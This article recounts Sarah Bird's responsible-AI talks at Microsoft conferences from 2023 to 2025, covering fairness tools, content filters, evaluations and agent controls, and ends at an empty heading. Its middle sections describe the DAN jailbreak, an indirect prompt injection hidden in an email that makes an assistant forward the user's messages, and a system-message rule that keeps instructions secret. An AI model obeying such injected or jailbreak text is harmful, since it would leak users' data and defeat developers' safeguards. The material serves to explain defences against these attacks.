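# Sarah Bird's talks on responsible AI at Microsoft Build and Ignite, 2023–2025

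## Sarah Bird, the two conferences and the fairness tools that came first

Sarah Bird is a computer scientist who leads responsible-AI engineering at Microsoft as its Chief Product Officer of Responsible AI. "Responsible AI" is Microsoft's name for the principles, internal rules and software it uses to try to make AI systems fair, safe, private, secure, inclusive, transparent and accountable. Between 2023 and 2025, Bird spoke repeatedly at the company's two yearly conferences, Build and Ignite. Build is held in spring for software developers, and Ignite is held in autumn for the IT professionals who run software inside organisations.

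The tools Bird worked on before 2023 mostly examined predictive models, such as those that approve loans or flag transactions, and measured, among other things, whether a model treated groups of people alike. By late 2025 she was speaking about agents, AI systems that use tools and take actions on a user's behalf. Microsoft launches products at both conferences, so a tool that Bird demonstrated might have been new that day, months old, or announced by a colleague in another session.

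### From research to product engineering

Bird earned her doctorate at Berkeley under the Turing Award winner Dave Patterson, along with Krste Asanović and Burton Smith, according to her Microsoft profile, *Sarah Bird*. She helped found the AI ethics group at Facebook, now Meta. At Microsoft, she was one of the founding researchers of the FATE (fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics) research group and contributed to the Responsible AI Standard, which turns the company's principles into requirements for its product teams.

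Her title varied by source in 2023. QCon New York, a conference for software engineers, listed her as Responsible AI Lead for Azure AI, the AI arm of Microsoft's cloud business. The Women in Tech Show's *Microsoft Build* (2023), a podcast in a series on that year's Build speakers, gave her title as "Engineering Lead". She was Chief Product Officer by Ignite 2024 and still is. She also heads Microsoft's engineering and research site in New York, and her team recently released two open-source projects: ASSERT, which automates safety evaluations, and Agent Control Specification, a standard for the controls placed on agents.

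Her biographies all describe her work on released products. TWIML AI's *Sarah Bird*, a speaker page from a machine-learning podcast, credits her with leading responsible-AI development for GitHub Copilot, which writes code, and leading the cross-company team that worked on the new Bing, Microsoft's search engine with a built-in chatbot. Microsoft had launched that version of Bing in February 2023, three months before Build, so Bird came to the conference with practical experience of generative AI and with tools that she and her colleagues had designed for other purposes.

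### Keynotes, breakouts and the list of sessions

A keynote is a main-stage address to the whole conference, while a breakout is one of many technical talks that run in parallel, so its audience has chosen the subject. TechRadar's *AI at Microsoft Ignite 2024* shows the difference. The opening keynote was scheduled for two and a half hours, and its named speakers were chief executive Satya Nadella and three of his executive vice presidents. Bird was the primary speaker at a 45-minute breakout the next day, one of 215 sessions on AI at the conference.

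Bird's only confirmed keynote appearance at Build or Ignite was at Build 2023, where she spoke during the keynote by Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud and AI division. Three weeks later, she gave her own 45-minute keynote at QCon New York, *Building and Using Generative AI Responsibly* (2023), about GitHub Copilot and Bing Chat.

| Conference | Date | Session | Format | Co-speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
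| Build 2023 | May 2023 | Slot in Scott Guthrie's keynote | Keynote | Scott Guthrie |
| Build 2023 | 23 May 2023, 4 pm Pacific | Building and Using AI Models Responsibly | Breakout | Mehrnoosh Sameki, Wenxin Wei |
| Build 2023 | May 2023 | Two discussions, one of them a question-and-answer session on the breakout (DIS212H) | Discussion | Not listed |
| Ignite 2023 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
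| Build 2024 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Ignite 2024 | 20 November 2024, 8:30 am Chicago | Trustworthy AI: Future trends and best practices (BRK129) | Breakout | Sumit Bhattacharyya, Anna Maria Brunnhofer-Pedemonte, John Israel, Markus Mooslechner, Herain Oberoi |
| Ignite 2024 | 20 November 2024, 5 pm Chicago | Trustworthy AI: Advanced AI risk evaluation and mitigation (BRK113) | Breakout | Anna Maria Brunnhofer-Pedemonte, Markus Mooslechner, Mehrnoosh Sameki, Paul Shealy |
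| Ignite 2024 | November 2024 | Segment on safe and reliable generative AI for enterprises (Studio23) | Studio segment | None |
| Ignite 2024 | November 2024 | Chat on trustworthy AI, with audience questions (COM1034) | Discussion | Sjoukje Zaal |
| Build 2025 | May 2025 | Talk on security practices for AI; official title not found | Talk | Neta Haiby |
| Ignite 2025 | 18 November 2025, 1 pm Pacific | Build and Manage AI Apps with Your Agent Factory (BRK1706) | "Innovation Session" | Yina Arenas, Amanda Silver |

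"Not checked" leaves open whether Bird spoke at Ignite 2023 or Build 2024; it is no evidence that she stayed away.

The evidence for the other rows is uneven too. It is good for the Build 2023 breakout. Microsoft published a timetable with the hour and all three speakers, which put the talk directly after Andrej Karpathy's "State of GPT", and a separate Microsoft guide lists it as a breakout. The evidence for the question-and-answer session is weaker, because its entry in the talk index cotalks.dev, *Building and using AI models responsibly Q&A* (2023), has no name in the speaker field. The dates of the two Ignite 2024 breakouts come from Microsoft's page for a co-speaker, *Anna Maria Brunnhofer-Pedemonte*. The times are converted from Greenwich time to local time in Chicago, where the conference took place. No recording of the chat with Zaal, chief technology officer at the consultancy Capgemini,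 is available on demand.

The record of Bird's appearance at Build 2025 consists of press reports. Gizmodo and Windows Central both report that she was on stage with Haiby, Microsoft's head of AI security, at a session that protesters interrupted.

The evidence for Bird's session at Ignite 2025 dates from before the event. In a guide for developers, Microsoft (2025) announced that Arenas, Bird and Silver would speak at BRK1706 straight after the opening keynote. The company called this an "Innovation Session" and gave it a breakout code, so it ranked somewhere between the main stage and the ordinary parallel talks. A talk with the same title, by the same three people and Marco Casalaina, later appeared on the programme of AI Dev Days, a separate Microsoft event that offered highlights from Ignite, so the Ignite session probably went ahead as planned. Ignite 2025 had at least two more sessions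 on responsible AI, BRK202 and BRK212, but the Microsoft guide that lists them names no speakers, and no evidence links Bird to either.

Bird's co-speakers reflect a change in how Microsoft presented responsible AI. In 2023 she shared the breakout session with Sameki, who had worked on the fairness tools, and one other presenter. In 2024 she spoke with Oberoi, who managed Microsoft's data security and compliance products, and with outside companies, including a health-care business and a film studio. Her partner at Build 2025 ran AI security, and at Ignite 2025 Microsoft billed her with the leaders of its platform for building agents. Responsible AI had begun as a specialism with its own tools and experts, but by the end of the period Microsoft was presenting it as one part of security and of the developer platform.

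### What the earlier tools took in and produced

Fairlearn, InterpretML, SmartNoise and the Responsible AI dashboard made up most of the older work. TWIML AI credits Bird with leading product development for the first three. QCon New York's biography more precisely lists her as a co-founder of Fairlearn and SmartNoise and a leader in the InterpretML project. Sameki's biography on a Microsoft page for Ignite 2024 also lists Sameki as a co-founder of Fairlearn, as well as of the Error Analysis tool and the Responsible AI Toolbox, the open-source collection that contains the dashboard. Microsoft's current profile of Bird counts ONNX and PyTorch 1.0 among her "responsible AI tools", although ONNX is a file format for moving models between programs and PyTorch is a general library for building them.

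Fairlearn is a Python library that compares a model's behaviour across groups. The user supplies the model's predictions, the correct answers, and a sensitive attribute such as sex or age band. Fairlearn splits the cases by that attribute, computes a chosen measure for each group, such as accuracy or the share of people approved, and reports the gaps. It can also try to shrink them. One method retrains the model repeatedly, each time giving more weight to the cases that contribute to the gap. Another leaves the model unchanged and sets a different cut-off score for each group, so a lender or employer must know each applicant's group when deciding, which anti-discrimination law may forbid.

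InterpretML deals with the reasons for a prediction. Its best-known component, the explainable boosting machine, learns a separate curve for each input and adds the curves together:

score = baseline + f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + f₃(years in job) + …

The model then converts the score into a probability. Because the parts add up, a user can plot the income curve to see how income affects the score, or take one rejected applicant and see how many points each input took off the score. The library can also combine pairs of inputs where they matter jointly. For models too complex to read this way, InterpretML includes methods that vary the inputs around a single case to estimate how much each one affected the result, though these estimates are approximate and can mislead.

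SmartNoise protects the people in a data set. Microsoft built it with OpenDP, a project based at Harvard, on a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. Take two data sets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's record. A method M for answering questions about them satisfies the guarantee if, for every set S of possible answers,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. The smaller it is, the less any answer can reveal about whether a given person is in the data. SmartNoise takes a query and a value of ε and returns an answer with random noise added. For a simple count, the standard noise at ε = 0.5 keeps the published figure within 6 of the true one about 95% of the time. An error of 6 is negligible in a count of a million people but large in a count of 42.

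The Responsible AI dashboard gathered several such tools on one screen. A user gives it a trained model, the training and test data, and the name of the column the model predicts. The dashboard sorts the test cases into a tree to find groups where errors cluster. This can reveal that a model with 90% accuracy overall fails half the time for, say, young applicants with short credit histories. The dashboard also shows measures by group, InterpretML-style explanations, and counterfactuals, which are the smallest changes to a person's data that would have flipped the decision.

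### A fairness measure at work, and where it stops working

Suppose a bank's model approves 60 of 100 applicants in group A and 42 of 100 in group B. The selection rates are 0.60 and 0.42. Fairlearn would report a difference of 0.60 − 0.42 = 0.18 and a ratio of 0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70. Equal treatment in this sense, known as demographic parity, would give a difference of 0 and a ratio of 1. US guidelines on hiring from 1978 took a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination, and by that rule of thumb the model falls short. Group B would need 48 approvals to reach the line. (Had the bank published group B's count through SmartNoise at ε = 0.5, the noise alone could have turned 42 into 48.)

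The gap may or may not be unfair. If 70 people in group A and 49 in group B would repay, and everyone the model approved is among them, then it approves 60 of 70 good borrowers in one group and 42 of 49 in the other. That is six in seven in both groups, and it approves no bad borrowers in either, so it treats the groups identically by a second standard, called equalised odds. To approve 60 people in group B as well, the bank would have to lend to at least 11 who will not repay. Software cannot settle which standard should count, because that depends on why fewer people in group B are able to repay and on what the bank owes them. Fairlearn can measure the model against each standard and show the trade-off between them.

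These calculations all depend on three features of yes-or-no predictions that free text lacks: each applicant gets one decision, "yes" is plainly the better one, and the bank can look up who belongs to which group.

Now suppose that the bank asks a language model to write to all 200 applicants and explain its decision. Everyone gets a letter, so the selection rate is 1.00 in both groups and the ratio is a perfect 1.00. But the letters to group B may still be more curt, or may hint that the applicant is careless with money, and the wording will change if the model is run again. A chatbot can also harm people who never read its text, for example by insulting an ethnic group in a conversation with someone outside it, and then there is no applicant to enter in the table.

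A developer can still get numbers by asking a yes-or-no question about each text, such as whether it demeans a group, and counting the answers. But the hard part shifts from comparing rates to defining the harm, because someone has to choose the question and write down what counts as demeaning. Someone also has to find a person or a model to judge thousands of outputs.

Microsoft kept the older approach when it took up the newer one. At Build 2023 it extended the Responsible AI dashboard to text and image data as a preview, a trial version without full guarantees. This was only a modest step towards generative AI, because the extension served models that sort text or pictures under fixed labels or locate objects in an image, and their answers can still be counted as right or wrong. Bird's breakout session at the same conference dealt with generative systems, whose output is not limited to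 a fixed set of labels. In its summary of the session, Microsoft (2023) mentions demonstrations of the content filters in Azure OpenAI Service, through which the company sells access to OpenAI's models, and of ways to check whether a change to a prompt had worked.

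## Filters and commitments for generative AI, 2023–2024

In Guthrie's keynote at Build 2023, Bird demonstrated Azure AI Content Safety, a cloud service that detects harmful text and images and grades the severity of the harm. She showed it rating input for violence, self-harm, sexual content and hate speech. In the same keynote, her colleague Seth Juarez demonstrated prompt flow, a tool for building and testing applications on language models. Content Safety also worked inside prompt flow, and Microsoft's recap of the event mentions a content-safety test there.

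Microsoft launched Azure AI Content Safety as a preview on 23 May 2023, but its classifiers were older. In the launch post, *Introducing Azure AI Content Safety*, Zarfati (2023) named Bing and Azure OpenAI Service among the products that used them to block prompts and answers. Customers could now send their own text and pictures to the same classifiers.

*An AI Guide to Microsoft Build 2023* (NatalieM, 2023) lists Bird and Zarfati for a question-and-answer session on the service the next afternoon. For the questions on Bird's own breakout, it lists Besmira Nushi and Mehrnoosh Sameki. Bird probably did not take part in those, because she was scheduled for another discussion at the same time, "Responsibility and safety when building AI".

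### From a score to a decision

When an application sends text or an image to the service, the service rates it separately for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, giving each a severity level of 0 (safe), 2 (low), 4 (medium) or 6 (high). The application then compares each level with a threshold the customer has chosen and allows the content, blocks it or sends it to a person for review.

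Zarfati's example was a sentence that starts in English and ends in French, about twisting a man's arm and punching him until he passes out. It scored 4 for violence and 0 for the other three categories, and it failed because Zarfati had set the violence threshold to low. The customer did not have to specify the language because Microsoft had trained the text model on more than 100 languages, though it officially supported only eight.

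In Azure OpenAI Service, Microsoft runs the check for the customer on both the user's prompt and the model's answer. The default setting, which can be changed, blocks anything rated medium or above.

| Filter setting | Level 0 | Level 2 | Level 4 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (strictest) | Allow | Block | Block | Block |
| Medium (default) | Allow | Allow | Block | Block |
| High | Allow | Allow | Allow | Block |

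Zarfati's sentence would also be blocked at the default, but a publisher of crime fiction that chose "high" would let it through. The filter does not add scores across categories, so an answer that scores 2 for hate and 2 for violence passes at the default because neither score reaches 4.

Human review makes most sense on forums and games platforms, where posts can wait. Microsoft's *AI-powered content safety*, a sales guide from 2023, describes blocking high-risk posts, automatically approving low-risk ones, and sending medium-risk ones to a moderator, ranked by risk level, topic and the user's reputation. A chatbot, however, has to answer at once. If the filter in Azure OpenAI Service finds a violation in the prompt or the answer, generation stops and an error message appears.

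From 1 June 2023, the preview cost $1.50 per 1,000 images and $0.75 per 1,000 text records, according to Microsoft's *Book of News* (2023), the company's list of its Build announcements. If each message counts as one record, screening a million questions and a million answers would cost $1,500.

### General release and a school chatbot

The full commercial release came in October 2023, and Dunn (2023) told developers about it on the 22nd in *Responsible AI and content safety*. Customers could use the service with open-source models, other companies' models and posts written by people. Bird told Microsoft's news site that the technology had been essential to releasing chat features in Bing, GitHub Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot responsibly. She considered its adjustable settings a key advantage, since violent language is probably more acceptable on a games platform than in a classroom.

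The classroom was in South Australia, where the Department for Education had just tried out EdChat, a chatbot for school research, with nearly 1,500 students and 150 teachers in eight secondary schools. Azure AI Content Safety blocked unsuitable questions and filtered harmful answers. Simon Chapman, the department's director of digital architecture, called the service "a must-have" and said the department could not have moved so fast without it.

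That endorsement comes from a customer, appears on Microsoft's own site and is mostly about speed. Microsoft gave no count of what the filters blocked, missed or blocked by mistake, and the department was still evaluating the pilot. Microsoft was still using EdChat as an example in September 2024. By then, New York City's public schools were piloting their own chat system.

Bird acknowledged that separate checks on an image and its caption can miss a meme that is offensive only when the two are combined. She said that work on models that handle both at once would improve detection.

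### Four layers of protection

Developers were not supposed to rely on the filter alone. In a post on Microsoft's Azure blog after Ignite 2023, Bird described four layers that most production applications need: the model, the safety system, the system message with its source material, and the user experience. The system message, which Microsoft then called the "metaprompt", contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. The platform can supply the first two layers for many applications at once, but each application's developer has to design the other two because they depend on what the application is for.

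A reader might ask a news chatbot for the full text of a copyrighted article. The developer may have picked a model whose maker trained it to refuse such requests. If the model answers anyway, a separate safety system can catch the copied passage. The system message can tell the model to summarise articles and to work only from documents the application has retrieved. The interface can cap the length of answers, link to the original and remind the reader that an AI wrote the summary. Each layer will sometimes fail, and the design depends on at least one working for each request.

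Bird also taught this material on Microsoft's AI Show, which Juarez hosts. *Announcing Azure AI Content Safety* reviewed the Build keynote, then spent about ten minutes on the safety system and nine on the system message. Another episode, *Being Responsible with Generative AI*, followed four steps: identify the possible harms, measure them, mitigate them, and operate the finished application. It spent more than 18 minutes on mitigation, which includes the layers, and five on measurement.

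### How much the wording of a system message matters

Bird's breakout at Build 2023 included a sample system message, which a developer copied into Japanese notes titled *責任あるAIのためのプロンプトエンジニアリング* ("Prompt engineering for responsible AI"). The sample instructed the model to base factual statements on search results and to add nothing when the results were insufficient. The model had to stay polite, refuse to argue and decline jokes that could hurt a group of people. If a user asked to see or change these rules, it had to decline because they were "confidential and permanent".

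A Microsoft slide compares the effects of four system messages by "defect rate", apparently the share of answers in which a chatbot copied material such as news articles, lyrics or books.

| Instruction in the system message | Defect rate |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| Do not copy such content | 43% |
| Do not copy it; give only a short summary | 12% |
| If the user requests such content, switch to a mode that only summarises search results | Under 1% |

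A bare prohibition removed about a third of the defects. Adding a permitted alternative removed more than four-fifths, and tying that alternative to a specific situation removed nearly all of them. Another Microsoft post, citing what it calls the company's internal research, also concludes that a conditional rule often works better than a prohibition. It warns developers not to use system messages on their own.

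The slide comes from *Evaluating and designing responsible AI systems for the real world* (Jepchumba, 2024), an 18 March 2024 deck by a Microsoft colleague of Bird's. Its figures do not appear in the Japanese notes on Bird's breakout or in any other record of her talks, so they cannot be credited to her.

The figures are also hard to use outside the slide, which doesn't give the sample size, name the model or describe the test prompts. "Under 1%" means no failures in a test of 100 prompts, but it could mean 99 failures in a test of 10,000. If the team refined its wording on the same prompts that it then used for scoring, the last figure would make the instruction look more effective than it is. The slide also doesn't show how the instructions affect legitimate requests. A chatbot that answered every question with a summary would have a low defect rate, but it would fail a user who wanted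 a Keats poem that is out of copyright. The ranking of the four instructions is plausible, and a developer could test it in an afternoon, but the percentages should not be applied to other applications.

### Jailbreaks and copied text

A system message has a more basic weakness. The model receives both the system message and the user's input as text, so a user can write a prompt that tries to override the developer's rules. This is called direct prompt injection, or a "jailbreak". One well-known version tells the model to play a character called DAN, for "Do Anything Now", who has no restrictions.

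At Ignite 2023, Microsoft introduced jailbreak risk detection, a classifier that inspects the prompt before the model acts on it. According to Zarfati (2023), in *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service*, it looks for the pattern and intent of an attack, regardless of how the model might respond. These attacks include requests to change the rules, role play, and encoded instructions. The four harm classifiers could miss them because a request to pretend to be someone else contains no violence or hate.

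Protected material detection, which Microsoft announced on the same day, searches the model's output for sequences of words that also appear in an index of known text, such as lyrics, recipes and articles. A second index holds code from public GitHub repositories, and a match there comes with the repository's name and licence. The detector will miss text outside the index and probably close paraphrases too. The text and code detectors were both in preview and off by default.

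Microsoft also loosened some controls at Ignite 2023. Customers had previously only been able to make the harm filters stricter than the default, but now any customer could choose to block only high-severity content. Customers still needed Microsoft's approval to switch the filters off or to use a forthcoming "asynchronous" mode, which would show an answer word by word while the filter was still checking it. Zarfati acknowledged that users of this faster mode might see some harmful text before the filter caught up.

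### Hidden instructions and unsupported answers

Bird announced the next set of tools herself, on 28 March 2024; her author page at Microsoft lists the post. Jailbreak risk detection became part of Prompt Shields, which added a second classifier for indirect prompt injection. In an indirect attack the user is innocent and the instructions are in something that the model reads. An email might contain a line, invisible on screen, that tells an assistant to forward the user's other messages to a stranger. According to Microsoft's *Announcing new tools in Azure AI*, such attacks could end in the takeover of an account. The new shield examines documents for planted instructions before they reach the model. (Microsoft later added a related technique called Spotlighting.)

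The March post also introduced groundedness detection, which looks for statements in an answer that the source material does not support. If a shop's policy allows returns within 30 days and its chatbot promises 60, the detector should flag the promise. A grounded answer can still be wrong if the source is wrong, as when a chatbot repeats an out-of-date policy.

Krill, who covered the announcement for the technology press, reported that only safety evaluations, which test an application before release, were available as a preview in Azure AI Studio, Microsoft's toolkit for building AI applications. The other features had not yet reached the toolkit, but developers could already try the new shield in Azure AI Content Safety. Outside researchers have since found ways to get attacks past filters of this kind.

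### Correction and its critics

In September 2024 Microsoft added a correction feature, in preview, to groundedness detection, so that it could rewrite unsupported statements as well as flag them. The feature corrects an answer before the user sees it. According to Euronews' *Microsoft claims new AI correction feature can fix hallucinations*, the software highlights the faulty passage, generates an explanation of the error, and has a generative model rewrite the passage. In the returns example, it would change "60 days" to "30 days". The feature worked with models from several companies, including Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft unveils new Correction tool to address AI hallucination*.

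Os Keyes, a doctoral candidate at the University of Washington, objected that fabrication is part of how language models work. The models predict likely text from patterns in their training data and have no store of knowledge, so a tool added afterwards cannot remove the problem. Techeconomy's *Microsoft unveils Correction tool to tackle AI hallucinations but experts urge caution* also named Mike Cook, a research fellow at Queen Mary University, among the sceptics.

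Microsoft had conceded much of this, saying that correction aligns answers better with the underlying documents but does not guarantee accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool*. The feature can be useful for that narrower purpose even if Keyes is right, because a model can compare a sentence with a document more easily than it can answer from memory. But the rewriting model can also make mistakes, and if the returns policy has changed to 60 days and nobody has updated the document, correction will replace a true answer with a false one.

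Microsoft's marketing of the correction feature was less careful than its caveat. Microsoft wrote in a post that correction lets organisations offer chatbots to customers "with confidence". In the same post, it advised them to also adjust the system message and connect the application to reliable data, which is sounder advice because the feature can be no better than the documents it works from.

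By 2026 Microsoft had moved these controls to Microsoft Foundry, the successor to Azure AI Studio, and renamed some of them. Microsoft's training course *Implement security for AI* calls the controls that check prompts and responses "guardrails", and teaches customers to set up content filters and blocklists (lists of forbidden terms) as part of them. Azure OpenAI Service has become "Azure OpenAI in Foundry Models".

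### Promises made beside the tools

Microsoft presented its safety tools together with public commitments, though Bird did not announce the commitments herself. At Build 2023, in the same post that introduced Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft (2023) promised users of Microsoft Designer and Bing Image Creator that within months they would be able to check whether an image or video came from AI. The software would attach a record of the file's origin and sign it cryptographically, so that anyone could detect changes to it. The promise covered only what those two products made. A missing record is weak evidence that an image or video wasn't made by AI, because other generators may not add one and a screenshot loses it.

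In July 2023 Microsoft and other AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, which Jepchumba's deck summarises. The companies agreed to test their systems by attacking them, share safety information, help people recognise AI-generated content, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and reward people who report vulnerabilities responsibly. They also agreed to be open about what their systems could and could not do.

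Microsoft added its own promises to follow the risk-management framework of NIST, the US standards agency, and to publish a yearly report on how it governed responsible AI. It also promised to support a licensing regime for highly capable models and a national registry of high-risk systems, both of which only a government could create. The commitments set no penalty for a company that failed to meet them.

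The copyright commitment was a promise to paying customers, and it had stricter conditions. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend commercial customers of its Copilots against copyright suits over the output, and to pay any resulting judgment or settlement. In November it extended the promise to customers who built their own applications on Azure OpenAI Service. They could not set out to infringe, and they had to use the safeguards Microsoft required, including a system message against copying and, depending on the use, protected material detection. At Ignite 2023 that detector was off by default, so a customer who never changed the settings could have been left without the commitment's legal protection.

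## Testing applications and supervising agents, 2024–2025

A content filter checks one message at a time. If it blocks 50 answers in a week, the developer knows about those 50, but not how many harmful answers reached users or whether last week's change to the system message helped. To find out, the developer has to send the application a large set of prompts, score the answers and count the failures. In 2024 Microsoft's responsible-AI sessions turned to this kind of testing. In Ray's September 2024 feature on Microsoft's news site, *Measurement is the key to helping keep AI on track*, Bird called it "the most important thing in responsible AI right now".

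Microsoft's older tools were not enough for testing applications built on language models. In the Microsoft forum thread *Responsible AI* (2024), a customer asked about the Responsible AI dashboard shortly after Build 2024. The company replied that the dashboard was useful for traditional models but that language models "require different techniques". The content filters also left gaps, because many failures fall outside their four categories of harm. *Shaping tomorrow* (nbabar, 2024), a Microsoft post for Build 2024, gives the examples of models inventing web addresses, making up data and apologising for no reason.

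### A safety evaluation, step by step

Microsoft released safety evaluations in March 2024, two months before Build. A school might, for example, use them to learn how often its homework chatbot gives answers that demean disabled people.

The first step is to define the harm. At Microsoft, a team under the researcher Hanna Wallach does this. The team includes linguists and borrows methods from the social sciences. To study this harm, it worked with the company's accessibility office, asked community leaders about disabled people's experiences with AI, and identified how a system's responses can reflect prejudice.

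A language model then writes test prompts, posing as a user trying to draw out the harm. The software collects the chatbot's replies, and a model scores each one against guidelines based on the definition. The result is a defect rate, the share of replies that fail. Experts regularly audit the process to check that the scores match people's ratings.

The weakest point is the model that acts as judge. Suppose that 20 of the chatbot's 1,000 replies, or 2%, are demeaning. The judge catches 90% of the demeaning replies and wrongly flags 3% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 18 of the 20 and about 29 of the other 980, and the school sees a defect rate of 4.7%. The developer then rewrites the system message, which halves the number of demeaning replies to 10. The judge flags 9 of those and about 30 harmless ones, so the reported rate falls by less than a fifth, to 3.9%.

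The school can correct for this if it knows how often the judge errs:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the first test, that gives (4.74% − 3%) ÷ (90% − 3%) = 2%. But people have to label a sample of replies by hand to estimate the two error rates, which may not carry over to another language, subject or age group. Missed harms are more dangerous than false alarms. If the judge and the chatbot are built on similar models, both may treat the same insult as harmless, and the measured defect rate will be too low. An audit of the scores cannot reveal a harm that none of the test prompts provoked.

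In Bird's account of the method, automated tests show how a system behaves at scale, while experts set the standard that the judge has to meet. She told Ray that making an AI system "behave like the experts" takes a lot of work. She had discussed the same balance two months earlier in TWIML AI's *How Microsoft Scales Testing and Safety for Generative AI with Sarah Bird* (2024), a podcast episode that Microsoft sponsored. Its summary covers combining automated testing with human judgment and the need to adapt defences quickly when a system behaves unexpectedly. Bird drew on Bing Chat and on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot from 2016 that began posting abuse after users goaded it.

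Customers most need a figure for how well Microsoft's judges match its experts. In November 2024, Microsoft reported "improved human alignment scores" for its evaluators of answer quality, but its post did not give the scores.

### What Build 2024 added

At Build 2024, Microsoft extended testing into the period after release. It made Azure AI Studio generally available and added previews of two features, tracing and monitoring. Tracing helps a developer follow the steps between a prompt and its answer. If a chatbot gives the wrong returns policy, for example, the developer can see whether it retrieved the wrong document or misinterpreted the right one. Monitoring tracks quality, running costs and other measures while customers use the application, and sends alerts.

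At the conference, Prompt Shields and groundedness detection, which Bird had announced in March, also became available in preview as content filters in Azure OpenAI Service and Azure AI Studio. Microsoft promised a feature called Custom Categories that would let customers define their own filter and, in an emergency, deploy it in under an hour.

Bird's part in the conference is hard to establish. Microsoft held two breakouts on responsible AI, "Operationalize AI responsibly with Azure AI Studio" and "Safeguard your copilot with Azure AI", but its announcements do not name the speakers. The transcript of Guthrie's keynote, *Microsoft Build 2024* (Guthrie, Lamanna and Boyd, 2024), lists only those three in its heading. That is weak evidence that Bird was absent, because the heading also omits "Seth", whose later demonstration is mentioned on stage by Charles Lamanna, who ran Microsoft's business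 applications. Bird did sit on a panel about responsible AI and security that week with Vasu Jakkal, a corporate vice president for security, according to CRN's *Microsoft execs partners critical to achieving responsible AI security*. She spoke there about the importance of the outside firms that sell and install Microsoft's products.

### Ignite 2024: tests with every code change

At Ignite 2024, Bird co-presented BRK113, a technical session on the subject. Two of her co-speakers built the tools: Sameki led Microsoft's work on evaluating generative AI, and Paul Shealy ran the team that makes the software development kits for Azure AI. Microsoft recommended the recording to customers who wanted to see that week's evaluation features, most of which fell into three groups.

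One group extended safety evaluations from text to images and to exchanges that combine the two. Bird had acknowledged in 2023 that checking text and images separately could miss an offensive meme. The new tests could at least measure how often an application produced this kind of harmful content.

Another let developers run evaluations after each code change through GitHub Actions, a service that runs tasks automatically when a programmer saves a change to shared code. If a developer shortened a system message and the share of well-supported answers fell from 96% to 88%, the team would know the same day. Such tests are most useful for comparing versions, since a judge with steady biases can still detect a large change. Developers could also now do larger test runs in Microsoft's cloud.

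AI reports were for the people who approve an application. Each report would gather the application's purpose, possible risks, model details, filter settings and evaluation results, and a company could load it into its risk and compliance software. The feature was in private preview, so customers had to ask for access. With such a report, a governance team doesn't have to keep asking engineers for documents. But the engineers choose which tests to run, so a reader who sees only good scores has to ask which tests they left out.

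The guest speakers were Anna Maria Brunnhofer-Pedemonte, founder of the company Impact AI, and Markus Mooslechner, a producer at Terra Mater Studios. Mooslechner's studio had made an app that let the public follow Hera, a mission to study an asteroid. Microsoft's session page describes Brunnhofer-Pedemonte as an enthusiast for "real-world evals", but neither that page nor Microsoft's recap gives test results from the guests' projects.

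Bird's other breakout, BRK129, was broader. Microsoft advertised it as offering advice on emerging security threats, built-in safeguards, compliance and protecting sensitive data. The speakers included John Israel, a chief information security officer. Bird's studio segment was about keeping applications trustworthy in production.

### Why agents widen the problem

In the Build 2024 keynote, Lamanna announced that assistants made with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's low-code tool for building them, could start work without a message from a user. A change in a database could trigger an assistant to carry out a series of steps in the background.

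A year later, ZDNET's coverage of Build 2025 included the argument that agents need more protection because they use tools and act, so "the space of what can go wrong is much more significant". Briefly's *Microsoft makes building trustworthy AI agents easier and more secure*, an aggregator's extract from the ZDNET article, reproduces the quotation without naming the speaker. The speaker was probably Bird, because a second quotation refers to "our safety evaluation system", which is her area of work, but this is unconfirmed. A podcast episode listed on Podfriend does name Bird, who discusses three risks of systems whose agents divide up work and make decisions together.

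The argument is sound. If a shop's chatbot misreads the returns policy and wrongly promises a refund, an employee can still refuse to pay it, but an agent with access to the payment system would already have sent the money. A filter that checks only the agent's final message could miss the error, because "Your refund is on its way" looks harmless. Errors also accumulate over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, it completes ten steps without a mistake about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰), so almost one task in five contains at least one mistake.

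But actions are in one way easier to police than words, because a payment over $50 is easier to identify than a demeaning letter, about which people can disagree. Much of the supervision of agents can therefore use ordinary computer security: permissions, logs and approval by a second person. This helps explain why Bird shared her Build 2025 session with Haiby, the head of AI security. There is no evidence of which new tools they demonstrated.

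### The controls announced at Build 2025

*AI Content Safety Controls for Azure AI Foundry*, a summary by the analyst firm ESG, lists what Microsoft announced for people building agents. One was Spotlighting, which strengthened Prompt Shields against indirect prompt injection by marking outside text, such as an email or a web page, so that the model can tell it apart from the user's instructions. Microsoft researchers, including Zarfati, had reported in 2024 that the technique cut the success rate of the attacks they tested from over 50% to under 2%.

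The task adherence check compares what an agent is doing with its assigned task. If a user asks for a summary of the day's email and the agent starts sending messages, the check should flag the mismatch, whether the cause is a planted instruction or a misunderstanding. Continuous evaluation tests agents in use and shows their quality, safety and use of computing resources on one dashboard. It can reveal problems that appear only after release, such as a drop in quality when a supplier updates a model.

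Entra Agent ID gives each agent its own identity in the directory that holds a company's employee accounts, so an administrator can decide what the agent may open. At the time of Build, according to Microsoft, administrators would "soon" be able to restrict the conditions under which agents sign in, give them only the permissions they need, and monitor their sign-ins. Directions on Microsoft (2025), an independent newsletter, reported that the product was in preview and would also cover agents from some other companies, including Workday and ServiceNow.

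Microsoft (2025) justified the emphasis on identity by stating that attacks on identities account for nearly 80% of breaches. The figure covers breaches in general, but the same reasoning applies to agents. A hidden instruction could make an agent that handles invoices leak those invoices, but not payroll records it has no permission to open. Identity controls limit the damage from a compromised agent and make it easier to trace, while Spotlighting and task adherence checks try to prevent the agent from departing from its task in the first place.

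### Automated red teaming

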